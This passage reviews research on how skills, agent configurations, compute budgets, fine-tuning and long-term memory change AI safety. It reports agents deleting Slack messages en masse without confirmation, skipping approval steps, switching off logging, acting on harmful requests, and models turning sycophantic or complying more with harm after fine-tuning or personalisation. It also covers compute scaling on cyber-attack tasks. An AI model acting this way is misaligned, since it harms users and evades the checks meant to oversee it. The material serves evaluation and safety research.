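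Harmless skills can make an agent less safe too. In *Can Benign Skills Induce Misaligned Behavior in LLM Agents?*, Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026) ran five models on simulated household jobs, online tasks and computer work, with and without skills that described legitimate procedures. With the skills, the agents completed 10.3 percentage points more of the ordinary tasks, but they also took an unsafe action on 10.3 points more of the harmful requests (about 53%, up from 43%). One agent, for example, refused to put a mobile phone in a microwave when it had no skills, but with them it noted the danger and still switched the microwave on.

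As a control, Zhang and colleagues gave the agents random skills from the same collection. The unsafe share was 43.4%, about the same as with no skills. With unrelated text of the same length, it was 39.1%. The unsafe share rose when the skills fitted the task, which is also when they are useful, so extra text alone does not explain the increase. In tests with Alibaba's Qwen3-30B, removing the step-by-step procedures from the skills lowered the unsafe share by 7.7 to 19.4 points.

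With the same model, giving the agent skills made 50 of the 151 previously safe runs unsafe, and only 11 of the 165 previously unsafe runs safe. In 24 of the 50, the agent did something unsafe but failed to complete the harmful task, so a test that counts only completed harm would have missed those 24. When a checker reviewed each tool call before it ran, the share of unsafe runs fell below its level without skills, and the agent still completed more ordinary tasks than it had without skills. Even with the checker, the agent acted unsafely on 44% of harmful requests in the household jobs.

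### Careless set-ups

An agent can also do damage that nobody requested. In *CONTRA*, Nöther, Singla and Radanovic (2026) studied an agent modelled on OpenClaw, a personal assistant that keeps its instructions, schedule and notes about its user in editable text files. For each of the 473 most downloaded skills on one marketplace, they used a program to search for ordinary-looking settings that led the agent to cause harm in a simulation. The program found such settings for 75.1% of the skills, usually by changing only two or three files. In a smaller comparison, the search succeeded 38.2% of the time, while asking the agent outright for the harmful action succeeded only 1.3% of the time. An agent could therefore pass a test made up of harmful requests and still be dangerous with the wrong settings.

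The 75.1% figure measures what a persistent search can find, not how often ordinary users run into problems. An AI judge rated 91.8% of the damaging set-ups as benign, but some of them were at least reckless. One set-up described deletion as good "Digital Hygiene" and discouraged the agent from asking for confirmation, and it led to the mass deletion of messages on Slack, a workplace chat service.

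Other failures began with more common mistakes. Agents sometimes took a vague instruction to an extreme and deleted large numbers of files. When a user's instruction contradicted a safety warning in a skill or tool description, they often followed the user without mentioning the conflict. Some sent a message to the wrong person, then made things worse by sending many follow-up emails. Scheduled tasks were riskier than direct requests because agents running them rarely asked the user for approval before acting. Of the damaging set-ups, 68.7% involved a change to the schedule.

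The online essay *AIs will be used in “unhinged” configurations* collects examples from real use. Some programmers leave a coding agent running unattended overnight in a loop that repeats the same prompt until the task is done. A model with no date in its instructions and no search tool has to infer the date from its training data, and Google's Gemini 3 once denied that it was 2025 and accused the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy of fabricating the evidence. The essay also cites an experiment in which models complied more readily with harmful requests when real consequences seemed absent. A model that treats a real conversation as fiction may therefore be less careful. This is plausible, but the essay doesn't measure how much a missing date or an outdated system prompt changes the rate of harmful responses.

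### More computing, more ability

A computing budget limits how many tokens, or fragments of words, a system may process on a task. A larger budget helps partly because it allows more attempts. If each attempt succeeds with probability q, the chance that at least one of k independent attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − q)ᵏ. If q is 5%, twenty attempts give about a 64% chance of at least one success. A longer single run can also help, because the system has time to find and correct its mistakes.

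The computing budget affects the results of tests for dangerous abilities, such as hacking. In March 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, published *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, which it produced with the security company Irregular. About 8% of AISI's hacking tasks were solved only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Each doubling of the budget raised the success rate by roughly the same number of percentage points. A run with the 50-million limit cost about $10 on average, so ordinary users can afford these budgets.

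In AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, models attempted a simulated attack on a company network. Raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved their progress by up to 59% and required no technical expertise from the person running them.

The computing budget also affects estimates of a model's time horizon. AISI's *More compute, more capability* defines this as the length of task that a model completes 80% of the time, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. On hacking tasks, increasing the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens raised the estimate for the strongest models from roughly 2 hours to 14. The trend in time horizons over the past year was also about 60% steeper at the larger budget, because newer models gained more from the extra tokens. Longer tasks need more tokens, so a fixed limit cuts off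 the hardest ones first. No model completed a simulated attack that would take an expert about 20 hours until it had at least 30 million tokens.

A test run on a small budget becomes outdated as computing gets cheaper, even if the model never changes. If the success rate follows AISI's rough rule, it rises by a fixed number of percentage points with each doubling of tokens, so it rises by that amount for the same money each time the price of a token halves. AISI gives the example of a model that might succeed 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% with 50 million, or about 5.4 points per doubling. If the price fell to an eighth, the money that once bought a 5% success rate would buy about 21%. AISI therefore recommends reporting how success changes with the budget instead of giving a single score.

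A larger computing budget doesn't always improve performance. When Gringras had five models reason at length before answering, their scores on a mix of truthfulness, bias and factual questions changed by between −0.4 and +5.5 points. In AISI's comparison of models released up to February 2026, the newest still completed an average of fewer than two of the seven steps in a simulated attack on an industrial control system. *Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents* (2026) tested ten leading models on a broad mix of tasks and found that longer runs stopped helping after a point. Repeated attempts produced more correct answers, but the models often failed to identify which were correct.

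AISI found that extra computing helps most where an agent can check its own work, and that every model's score on HealthBench, a medical benchmark, levelled off within its usual budget. The formula for repeated attempts counts a success even if nobody can tell which attempt succeeded. This matters less for hacking, where the hacker can see that a break-in worked, than for medical advice, where a patient given twenty different answers usually can't tell which is right.

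## What changes when customers fine-tune the model?

If the garden shop fine-tunes its assistant on its past chats, the AI company's safety report no longer describes the model in use. Each training example usually pairs a request with a good answer, and a program adjusts the model's weights to make that answer more likely. Customers often run several passes, called epochs, through all the examples. After training, the weights are fixed again, unlike those of a system that keeps learning during use.

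### Adapters

Many customers save money by training an adapter, a small set of extra weights, and leaving the original weights alone. The usual method is low-rank adaptation, or LoRA. For each grid of weights W that it modifies, the model uses

W′ = W + (α/r) · BA,

where B and A are two thin grids that the training fills in, r (the rank) is the number of columns in B and of rows in A, and α scales the change. If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds about 16.8 million weights. At rank 16, B and A together hold 131,072, or 0.8% as many. But their product can change every weight in the grid, so a small adapter can still change the model's behaviour a great deal.

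### Why harmless examples can weaken refusals

Developers train a model to refuse harmful requests, so its refusals depend on the same weights as its grammar and arithmetic. Fine-tuning that improves its answers about garden chairs can also affect its refusals, and ordinary fine-tuning includes no check for this. In 2023, Xiangyu Qi and colleagues found that fine-tuning on harmless public datasets made OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and Meta's Llama-2-Chat more likely to answer harmful requests. They summarised the result in a 2024 policy brief for Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI).

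A model's safety can decline unevenly during fine-tuning. In *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained Alibaba's Qwen3-8B on 5,000 harmless examples and found that its weights moved steadily towards those of a copy trained on harmful answers. Its safety score fell only from about 5 to 4 while the weights were moving fastest, then dropped below 1 as the movement slowed, so a check early in the run would have missed most of the decline.

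One possible explanation is that the model can no longer tell harmful requests from harmless ones. *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (Cao, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 138 fine-tuned versions of eight models. In 84 of them, compliance with harmful requests had risen by at least 10 percentage points. For each original model, the researchers trained a probe, a simple classifier that uses the model's internal activity to separate the two kinds of request. They then applied the probe unchanged to the fine-tuned versions.

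At the end of the request, the probe still separated harmful from harmless requests almost perfectly in all 138 versions. Just before the answer begins, the separation had shrunk to a median of 38% of its original size in the versions with weakened refusals, compared with 87% in the others. So the model still encodes that a request is harmful, but refuses less often. Cao and colleagues leave open whether the change just before the answer causes the weaker refusals or only accompanies them.

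The content of the training examples seems to matter more than training itself. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) kept the questions from two harmless datasets but replaced the answers with the model's own. Training on these did much less damage than training on the original answers.

### The same training, different scores

Fraser and colleagues at the National Research Council of Canada mainly wanted to know how much a safety score depends on details that most people would ignore. They fine-tuned two small open models, Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B, on Dolly and Alpaca, two general collections of questions and answers. They repeated every run with five random seeds, which change details such as the order of the examples, and saved the model after each of five epochs. Including the runs on self-written answers, this produced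 150 saved versions. They tested safety with SORRY-Bench, a set of 440 unsafe requests, and an automatic judge decided whether each reply gave substantial help.

Both models became substantially more harmful after fine-tuning on either dataset, but the size of the increase varied. After four epochs on Dolly, Llama-3.2-1B had a harm score of 0.73 or 0.82 depending on the seed, a difference of about 40 requests out of 440. Some of this gap may come from random word choice in the replies, because testing the same saved version five times also gave different scores. The spread across these repeated tests was generally wider after fine-tuning than before. More random word choice raised Llama's average harm score but had no clear effect on Mistral's.

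Cao and colleagues found similar variation in larger models. Harmful compliance differed by a median of 5 points among three runs that varied only in their seed, and by 26 points in one case. A customer who trains and tests only once can't tell whether a low rate of harmful compliance is due to the training method or the seed.

Fraser and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini through OpenAI's service, and the model became safer on average. The service's log recorded a check against OpenAI's usage policies before the new model became available, so the company may have added protections that outsiders can't see. But when the fine-tuned model complied with requests for hate speech, some of its replies were more toxic than any the original had produced.

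### When a single letter counts as harmful

A second team at the council, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026), argued in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* that researchers should study the versions customers would really use, meaning those that do their task well. The team fine-tuned four small models on five datasets. For each pairing of model and dataset, they tried four adapter settings (two ranks and two choices of which layers to train) and ran each for five epochs. They tested the fine-tuned models on 1,840 safety questions from four sources, using Meta's Llama Guard 3 as the main judge.

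The harmful-response rate generally rose in the first one or two epochs and fell later. Accuracy on the task was usually highest after the last epoch, so customers would probably choose a late version. By then, both 8B models (about 8 billion weights each) were close to their starting rates on average, while Llama-1B's rate had risen and Qwen-4B's had fallen. The table gives harmful-response rates for the most accurate version of each model on the four datasets with checkable answers.

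| Model | Before | School maths | Science with reasoning | Science, one-letter answers | True or false |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-1B | 9.4% | 11.2% | 10.8% | 10.7% | 17.1% |
| Llama-8B | 5.1% | 6.9% | 3.6% | 6.5% | 7.8% |
| Qwen-4B | 27.0% | 8.5% | 14.2% | 48.7% | 5.2% |
| Qwen-8B | 6.8% | 7.0% | 5.7% | 35.8% | 7.1% |

The two highest figures, 48.7% and 35.8%, come mostly from a fault in the measurement, which counted a lost ability to hold a conversation as harm. Models trained to answer science questions with one letter often answered the safety questions with one letter too, and Llama Guard marked many of these replies as unsafe. The true-or-false training caused similar problems. When a user who had confessed to a murder asked for a guide to destroying the evidence, one model replied "FALSE", and Llama Guard marked that reply as unsafe.

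Vishnubhotla and colleagues recommend reporting perplexity next to every safety score. Perplexity measures how improbable a text is according to another language model, and high values suggest that the replies may be nonsense. They also suggest rewriting safety questions in the format of the customer's task. If the garden shop fine-tunes a model to sort messages into "refund", "delivery" and "urgent", the useful safety test checks whether it labels a message about a poisoned child as urgent.

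The choice of test questions can also reverse a result. After training on school maths, Llama-8B ended well below its starting rate on SORRY-Bench but above it on another set of harmful requests.

### Does fine-tuning usually make a model less safe?

The evidence suggests that fine-tuning on general questions and answers weakens a model's refusals. Cao and colleagues trained 21 adapters on each dataset, and refusals weakened in all 21 trained on Alpaca, 18 of those trained on Dolly and 15 of those trained on a set of coding instructions. Training on school maths or medical exam questions mostly changed compliance by only a few points, although maths raised it by 23 to 35 points in one model, OLMo-2-13B.

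The garden shop's chats probably resemble the first group more. *The Hidden Costs of Domain Fine-Tuning*, the closest published case, trained open models on 5,000 real customer support messages from a booking service. The share of unsafe requests that got a strong refusal fell from 42.6% to single digits, and the damage was worst when the messages contained personal data.

Errors by automatic judges explain only part of such results. In *Lost in Refusal*, Nikkumbh, Kang and Pham (2026) fine-tuned a small multilingual model on harmless instructions in English, Korean and Chinese. An automatic judge then flagged 17.9% of the model's Korean answers to harmful requests, up from 5.2%, with no detectable change in English. The increase was about as large when the training included no Korean. Three native Korean speakers from outside the team, who did not know which answers came from the fine-tuned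 model, also found an increase, but only about 40% to 75% as large. One of the researchers had read answers in the same way and found no clear increase. After fine-tuning, the judge also flagged 5.5 percentage points more of the Korean answers to harmless requests, so it was partly reacting to the new style of answer.

With longer training, harm rose or stayed high in the first Canadian study and fell in the second, but the two studies used different judges. The first study's judge counted replies that helped with an unsafe request, while the second's counted replies that were harmful in themselves. When Vishnubhotla and colleagues applied both measures to Llama-1B, the measures often moved in opposite directions, with compliance rising overall while harmfulness fell. The two studies' results may therefore differ partly because their judges counted different things.

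Studies of the same model and data report results that differ in ways that are hard to explain. After training Llama-3.1-8B on school maths, Cao and colleagues found that it complied with under 2% of harmful requests, and Vishnubhotla and colleagues measured a rise of about 2 points. *RefusalGuard* (2026), however, reports a substantial loss of safety. Medical models show a similar conflict. *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails* (2026) found that unsafe responses rose from 1.6% in Llama-3.1-8B to 61.2% in a medical version called UltraMedical, but only to 4.8% in another. But *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) found that UltraMedical training consistently improved safety on tests for robots that assist patients.

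Fine-tuning often weakens a model's refusals, especially when the training data is a broad set of questions and answers, but nobody can yet predict how much from a description of the data. *Safety Drift After Fine-Tuning*, which covers 100 models, including widely used medical and legal ones, found that the same model often improved on some safety tests and got worse on others.

### Fine-tuning that tries to preserve safety

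Researchers have proposed more than thirty ways to prevent or repair the damage. *SafeTune* (Seth, Sadhu and colleagues, 2026) sorts them into four kinds: correcting the weights after fine-tuning, restricting the fine-tuning itself, training the model to unlearn harmful content, and adjusting the model's internal activity during use. Several of the methods depend on the idea that safety occupies a separable part of the weights, which other researchers dispute.

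SafeLoRA aims to preserve a model's safety when customers fine-tune it with an adapter. It takes the difference between the model's weights before and after the developer's chat and safety training, and treats that difference as the part responsible for safety. If the adapter's update points in too different a direction, SafeLoRA keeps only the part of the update that lines up with that difference.

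Vishnubhotla and colleagues compared the most accurate versions of Llama-8B with and without SafeLoRA. On school maths, SafeLoRA cut the harmful-response rate from 6.9% to 3.2% and lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point. On science questions with reasoning, it lowered accuracy from 74.1% to 69.9%, and the harmful-response rate rose from 3.6% to 6.7%.

Nikkumbh and colleagues tested SafeGrad, which changes training steps that conflict with a set of example refusals. With SafeGrad, flagged Korean answers rose by 4.4 points, compared with 12.7 without it. Mixing the original model's refusals into the training data worked better, but it also made the model refuse harmless requests more often.

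Harmful responses can also remain common even when a safety measure lowers their average rate. *SafeGene* (2026) adds a reusable safety adapter to models from five families. Fine-tuning had raised the models' average harmful-response rate from 32.2% to 39.9%. The adapter lowered it to 28.4% with almost no change in accuracy.

### What a customer still has to test

The original model's safety report gives a customer a starting rate of compliance with harmful requests and a list of harms to check. It can't provide an upper bound on the fine-tuned model's rate, because nobody knows how much fine-tuning has changed the rate until somebody measures it. It is also a poor guide to which of two models will be safer after fine-tuning. In experiments by Cao and colleagues, Llama-3.1-8B complied with 0.7% of harmful requests before fine-tuning and Qwen3-32B with 2.1%. After adapter training on the same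 three instruction datasets, Llama complied with 34% to 59% and Qwen with 13% to 22%.

Whatever the law requires, the garden shop should therefore send the same harmful requests to the original and the fine-tuned assistant, with the same judge and randomness setting. It needs to test the exact version it will release, because another fine-tuning run on the same chats may produce a model that behaves differently, and to test in every language its customers use. It should also send harmless requests to check whether the assistant has started refusing ordinary questions and whether the judge now flags innocent answers. Somebody should read a sample of the replies, including some that the judge passed. If the shop retrains the assistant every month on new chats, it needs to test the new model each time.

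## What changes when an assistant remembers its user?

If the garden shop turns on long-term memory, the text the assistant's model receives changes, while the model's weights stay the same and the shop's instructions can too. Suppose a customer mentions over several months that she has a dog, that money is tight and that she sleeps badly. The software adds some of these remarks to her later requests, so she and a new customer may get different answers to the same question, and the shop tested only the answers to a new customer.

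### How long-term memory works

Most memory systems follow the steps that Xiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) describe in *MemSyco-Bench*. Software first extracts facts and preferences from a conversation, often using a language model. "My spaniel eats everything in the garden" might become "Customer has a dog". The software stores these notes outside the model. When the customer sends a new request, the software retrieves the notes that seem relevant and inserts them into the prompt, and the model responds to the combined text.

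To find relevant notes, the software usually turns the request and each note into a vector, a long list of numbers. Texts about similar subjects get vectors that point in similar directions. If q is the request's vector and v is the note's, their similarity is

S = (q · v) ÷ (|q| |v|),

which is the cosine of the angle between them. The software inserts the few notes with the highest scores. As Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Beyond Similarity*, a high score shows only that a note is close in subject to the request, and not that it ought to affect the answer.

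Some products skip this selection. According to *PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026), assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini usually put a fixed set of memories into the prompt at the start of each conversation. A remark about a user's divorce may then be in the prompt when the user asks for help with a spreadsheet.

Memory spares users from repeating themselves, and it can make answers safer. If a customer asks for something to kill slugs, an assistant with a note about her dog can warn her about pellets that would poison the dog. In *Recalling Too Well*, Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues (2026) looked at questions that a model had first answered wrongly. When the stored notes came from a user with the correct belief, the model switched to the right answer on 72% to 87% of moral questions and on 38% to 43% of questions about science and medicine.

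How much memory helps depends on the memory system and the model. Xiang and colleagues found that on requests for personal advice or recommendations, the small model Qwen3-8B was 45.7% accurate when given the full past conversation and 55.3% accurate when it used the memory system A-Mem instead. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, all seven memory systems they tested did worse than the full conversation.

### Harmless memories and harmful requests

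Guo, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *When Personalization Legitimizes Risks*, built the benchmark PS-Bench to measure whether ordinary memories of a user make a model less likely to refuse harmful requests. They gave five memory systems the chat histories of ten invented users, which dealt with hobbies, work, routines and plans. They then sent requests from existing safety benchmarks, covering eight kinds of harm such as self-harm, abuse and financial crime. The model answered each request twice, once with three retrieved memories in its prompt and once with the same instructions but no memories. The memories were true of the user, and nobody had planted them to trick the model.

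| Model | Harmful responses without memory | With memory (range over five systems) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 14.5% | 24.5% to 29.3% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 23.1% | 26.8% to 29.7% |
| Qwen3-235B | 11.8% | 19.9% to 24.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 8.6% | 14.0% to 22.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 9.0% | 21.4% to 30.9% |

The average rate rose in all 25 combinations of model and memory system. The smallest relative rise was 15.8% (GPT-4o-mini with Mem0) and the largest was 243.7% (DeepSeek-V3.2 with LDAgent). These two ended at similar rates, 26.8% and 30.9%, so their relative rises differ mainly because GPT-4o-mini was already much less safe without memory.

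For some types of request, the change was again larger than the average. Memory raised DeepSeek-V3.2's rate of harmful responses to requests about self-harm from 1% to between 20% and 40%. Requests for private information were an exception, as memory sometimes lowered the rate of harmful responses to them.

The design of the memory system also mattered. Mem0, which stores fairly abstract notes, had the smallest rise with four of the five models. Guo and colleagues suggest that detailed records of past events do more damage than abstract ones. But with GPT-4o, the smallest rise came from A-Mem, which keeps detailed records, so customers can't rely on this rule alone to choose a safe memory system.

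### Why a harmless memory can weaken a refusal

Guo and colleagues propose that a memory can make a harmful request look legitimate. In their example, a user who likes hiking asks for instructions the model would normally refuse to give. The software retrieves memories of the user's hiking trips, and the model treats the request as an innocent question about campfires.

To test this explanation, the researchers wrote extra conversations on five themes: irritability, depression, illness, money trouble and loneliness. They added each theme to the histories of two users and repeated the same harmful requests. With GPT-4o, the rate of harmful responses rose mainly when the theme matched the request, and stayed level or fell for other requests. If extra text in the prompt were enough to weaken refusals, the rate should have risen for every kind of request. The result is narrow, since it comes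 from one model, one memory system and two users per theme.

The researchers also rewrote harmful requests to fit each user's life, keeping them to one sentence without any tricks. Without memory, Qwen3-235B handled these about as safely as the originals, but with memory it gave far more harmful responses. The increase was largest for Deborah, an invented user who had lost family and close friends and relied on the assistant for emotional support, and small for Evan, whose chats were mostly about daily routine. A company that tests its assistant only on users like Evan could miss the risk to people like Deborah.

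Memories moved Qwen3-8B's internal representation of a harmful request towards that of harmless ones. By contrast, Cao and colleagues found that fine-tuned models still separated the two kinds of request but refused less often. However, the two teams measured different things, and some of the shift in Qwen3-8B may reflect the harmless text that the memories added to the prompt.

Guo and colleagues tried a simple remedy in which the agent, before the model answers, checks for memories that might make the request seem justified and adds a short reminder not to use personal details to excuse unsafe requests. With GPT-4o-mini, this lowered the rate of harmful responses from 28.7% to 19.6% for the memory system MemOS, from 28.5% to 19.4% for MemU, and from 29.7% to 24.1% for A-Mem.

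The reminder's effect on accuracy varied just as much. On questions about past conversations, the accuracy score barely changed with MemOS or MemU but fell by 18.6% with A-Mem. With MemOS and MemU, the harmful-response rate fell below the 23.1% that GPT-4o-mini had without any memory, so the reminder probably made the model more cautious in general. Its success is therefore weaker evidence for the proposed cause than it seems. A fairer comparison would give the model without memory a similar reminder.

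### Agreeing with what the user once said

Memory can also make an assistant too ready to agree with its user. Suppose a user once mentioned learning at school that the Great Wall of China is visible from space. Months later, the user asks whether this is true, and the assistant retrieves the old remark. When Xiang and colleagues placed mistaken remarks like this before factual questions, the accuracy of DeepSeek-V4-Flash fell from 56.1% to 40.2%.

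Pulipaka and colleagues tested 18 models on 500 samples, each with a question and 4 to 16 memories. Of these, 200 tested for leakage, where a memory from one part of the user's life affects an answer about another, as when a medical condition turns up in a work email. Another 200 tested whether the model agreed with the user's stored beliefs when the question called for an objective answer. The last 100 tested whether the model used memories it needed. The median failure rate was 53% for leakage and 97% for agreement.

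The researchers searched for samples that cause failures, so these rates don't measure how often models fail in ordinary use. One model generated questions and memories, and a search program kept varying them, favouring those that made three test models fail. The researchers tried the most damaging samples on three more models, and people then checked that the samples were realistic. The scoring raised the rates further, because each model answered each question three times and a single bad answer counted as a failure. If a question gets a bad answer half the time, the chance of at least one bad answer in three attempts is 1 − 0.5³, or 87.5%.

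The benchmark is more useful for comparing models. GPT-5.2 had the lowest failure rates for leakage (4%) and agreement (59%), but it didn't make full use of helpful memories in 23% of cases. Gemini 3 Pro had only a 4% failure rate for using helpful memories, but it failed every agreement sample. A company that chose a model because it uses helpful memories well could therefore get one that agrees with almost anything stored in its memory.

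Zhang and colleagues used the same 200 agreement questions but had real memory systems store and retrieve the notes. Across six models, the average failure rate was 19.3% without memory and between 37.5% and 44.9% with it. (The paper's table implies a slightly higher range, 39.8% to 45.1%.) GPT-5.1's rate rose only from 2.5% to about 8%, while Qwen3-8B's rose from 30.5% to between 76.5% and 90%.

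Gemini 3 Pro, which failed on all 200 agreement questions in PersistBench, failed on 35.5% to 43.5% of them here. The two studies differed in how they supplied memories to the model and how they judged the answers. A published failure rate is therefore a poor predictor of how a product that handles memory differently will perform. Comparing results with and without memory, using the same questions and the same judge, is more reliable. In Zhang and colleagues' results, the failure rate rose with memory for every model.

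### What gets lost in the notes

Part of the problem arises before the assistant retrieves anything from memory. Bensal and colleagues simulated conversations between an assistant and a user who expresses a mistaken belief. They asked GPT-5.2 a related question, giving it either the whole conversation or a memory system's notes on it, and counted how often the model abandoned a right answer for the user's mistaken one.

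On moral questions with a widely agreed answer, this happened in 5.7% of cases with the whole conversation. With notes, the rate was 18.1% for a memory system called Zep, 34.3% for MemOS and 41.2% for Mem0. On science and medicine, the rates were much lower, at 1.1% with the conversation and 2.6% to 3.7% with notes.

A likely reason is that the notes keep the user's claim and omit the assistant's correction. When the simulated assistant disputed the mistake instead of supporting it, the rate on moral questions fell from 24.8% to 15.7% with Zep, but only from 43.7% to 42.1% with Mem0. When the user then admitted the mistake in the same conversation, Mem0's rate fell to 6.9%. So Mem0 recorded the user's change of mind but seemed to omit the assistant's objections.

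Even when the software retrieves the right memory, the model can misuse it. In Xiang and colleagues' tests of three memory systems with Qwen3-8B, 61% to 62% of errors came after the software had found the relevant information. Outdated preferences caused particular trouble. When a user's preference had changed, A-Mem retrieved both the old and the new one in almost 99% of cases, but the model answered correctly in only 24% of those.

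Most of these conversations are artificial, but *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2025) used real ones. For two weeks, 38 American students asked a chatbot their everyday questions, an average of 90 each. The researchers condensed each student's history into a memory profile and gave it to five models, along with ten personal dilemmas from an online forum whose members had judged the person asking to be in the wrong. A reply counted as sycophantic if it didn't suggest that the person was at fault in any way.

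Jain and colleagues found that memory profiles raised the rate of sycophantic replies by 45 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33 for Claude Sonnet 4 and 16 for GPT-4.1 Mini. GPT-5.1 and Llama 4 Scout showed no significant change. For the first three models, the full conversations raised the rate by only 2 to 12 points. The memory profiles came with an instruction to personalise the reply, and the researchers suspect that this instruction contributed more to the increase than the facts about the user. If so, a company could reduce the problem by rewording the instruction. The students in the study had not faced the dilemmas themselves, so the results don't show how the models would have responded to their real problems.

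In its May 2025 review of the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI wrote that memory sometimes made sycophancy worse, but that it had no evidence of a broad increase (quoted in Willison, 2025). The later experiments provide such evidence for several models, but not for ChatGPT as people use it.

### Keeping out the wrong memories

Telling a model to be careful with memories can worsen its performance on some tasks. In Xiang and colleagues' tests, a warning to use memory only when appropriate helped DeepSeek-V4-Flash when a memory conflicted with the evidence, but lowered scores by 13 to 21 points on tasks that needed personal information. Asking the model "Are you sure?" mostly made results worse.

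Filtering the memories before they reach the model can fail in the same way. Pulipaka and colleagues admitted only memories whose similarity to the question passed a threshold. Raising the threshold from 0% to 60% cut leakage from 50% to 0% and agreement from 88% to 14%. But it also raised failures to use helpful memories from 20% to 97%, which is close to having no memory.

A trained filter seems to do better. Zhang and colleagues built a small network that learns from examples which memories suit which requests. With GPT-4o-mini and the personal assistant OpenClaw, the filter cut leakage from 27.0% to 3.5%, and the score on a general memory test rose slightly, from 38.9 to 40.8. A company that adds such a filter still has to test it on its own customers' requests, because the filter controls what information about each customer reaches the model.

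### Agents that write their own notes

Some personal agents decide what to write down, and may save a doubtful claim as fact. *Agents Don't Just Agree, They Remember* (Mao, Zhao et al., 2026) tested 16 models in two such agents, OpenClaw and Hermes-Agent, on 1,600 tasks. In each task, a user made a questionable claim in one chat. The researchers then wiped the conversation, leaving only the agent's notes, and asked three neutral questions in a new chat.

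In one case, a user insisted that throwing things away is never right and promoted a method called Sentimental Archiving. The agent saved this as a preference. Later the user asked for a decluttering guide for clients, and the agent told the clients to catalogue every item.

When the agent had saved a user's claim, its later answers relied on that claim in 68.1% of runs, compared with 35.6% when it had not. In 38.8% of runs, the agent recorded the claim with more authority than the user had given it, for instance by turning a passing opinion into a fact about the user. Saved claims also affected answers on unrelated subjects.

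The comparison may overstate the effect of saving, because an agent that already leans towards a claim may be more likely both to save it and to repeat it. Comparing runs of the same task reduces the difference from 32.5 to 28.4 percentage points, which suggests that the choice of task explains only a small part of it. Some of the failures are also debatable, because a user who asks an agent to follow a method in future may want it to do so.

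Newer models failed much less often. In Hermes-Agent, the failure rate was 70.8% for GPT-5.5 and 15.2% for GPT-6 Sol. But even the newest models failed more often when the agent had saved the claim (40.8%) than when it had not (16.8%).

Deleting a note should undo the damage, but asking the agent to delete it is unreliable. Mao and colleagues had users tell the agent, over two turns, to correct or delete the saved claim, yet about three quarters of the claims stayed in the notes. These requests still lowered Hermes-Agent's failure rate on the same subject from 36.3% to 30.3%. Retracting the claim in conversation, without mentioning the notes, lowered the rate only to 33.6%. A retraction worked far better in Bensal and colleagues' experiment, probably because it came before the software had made its notes.

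Remembered traits can also affect what an agent does with its tools. Zhang and colleagues gave agents 105 tasks in which a note about a trait such as the user's impatience might lead to errors like skipping an approval step or switching off logging. Claude Sonnet 4.6 made such errors in 22.9% of tasks without memory and in 77.1% to 91.4% with it. The average effect is less clear, because the paper's introduction gives an error rate of 5.1% without memory while its table implies about 39%.

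### Harms that no single reply shows

All these tests judge separate answers or short exchanges, but some harms could build up over months in which every reply looks acceptable. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (Li, Jiang and Liu, 2026) gives the example of someone who keeps asking whether a disagreement proves that other people can't be trusted. Each reply acknowledges the person's distress and offers a plausible reading of events. But over many conversations, the assistant may keep confirming the same story and learn which reassurances the person accepts.

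Tests of single replies miss an assistant that rarely questions its user's account of events. A reviewer who sees one supportive reply has no reason to object, since a good friend would also be supportive most of the time. The difference appears over many conversations. Suppose the friend would question the account in one conversation out of three, and the assistant in one out of a hundred. The chance of getting through 20 conversations without a challenge is then (2/3)²⁰, or about 0.03%, with the friend and 0.99²⁰, or about 82%, with the assistant.

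The best evidence on how steady agreement affects people comes from *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026). The researchers followed 1,364 Americans for three weeks. A control group had no chatbot, and the rest discussed personal matters every other day with a chatbot that was randomly assigned to agree with them, stay neutral or challenge them.

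By the end of the three-week study, people with the agreeable chatbot were nearly as inclined to take personal problems to it as to close friends and family. They rated their satisfaction with real social contact at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 in the neutral group. Both effects were small, and people did not spend less time with others. Participants felt increasingly understood over the study, even though the chatbot started afresh in each session. Memory might strengthen that feeling, but the study tested only the effect of agreement.

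Other findings are mixed. Li and colleagues cite a four-week trial in which the type of chatbot and conversation people were given had no significant effect on the outcomes measured. People who chose to use the chatbot more had worse outcomes, but they may have used it more because they were already struggling. Li and colleagues also cite research in which AI companions briefly reduced loneliness. Frequent use can also mean that the assistant is helping, so an assessment of dependence has to define in advance which changes count as harm.

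### Testing whole histories

The 2024 paper *Towards interactive evaluations for interaction harms in human-AI systems* argues that tests of isolated prompts miss harms from sustained use and wrongly assume that all users have the same experience. Li and colleagues propose testing whole interaction histories instead. Testers would vary how often a user raises a worry, the order in which they reveal personal details, the gaps between sessions and the memory settings. They would then check whether the assistant becomes more certain about something unresolved, or brings up a weakness that the user revealed in another context.

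Simulated users make such tests affordable. They also let testers change one memory, keep everything else the same and see whether the answer changes. With this method, PS-Bench shows that harmless memories can weaken refusals.

But tests with simulated users don't measure how often real people have such memories and make such requests, so they can't provide a failure rate for a live product. Simulated users also can't become lonely or dependent. When one writes "I only trust you now", the test measures only the assistant's reply. Claims about effects on people need studies of people, such as controlled trials or audits of personalised systems in real use.

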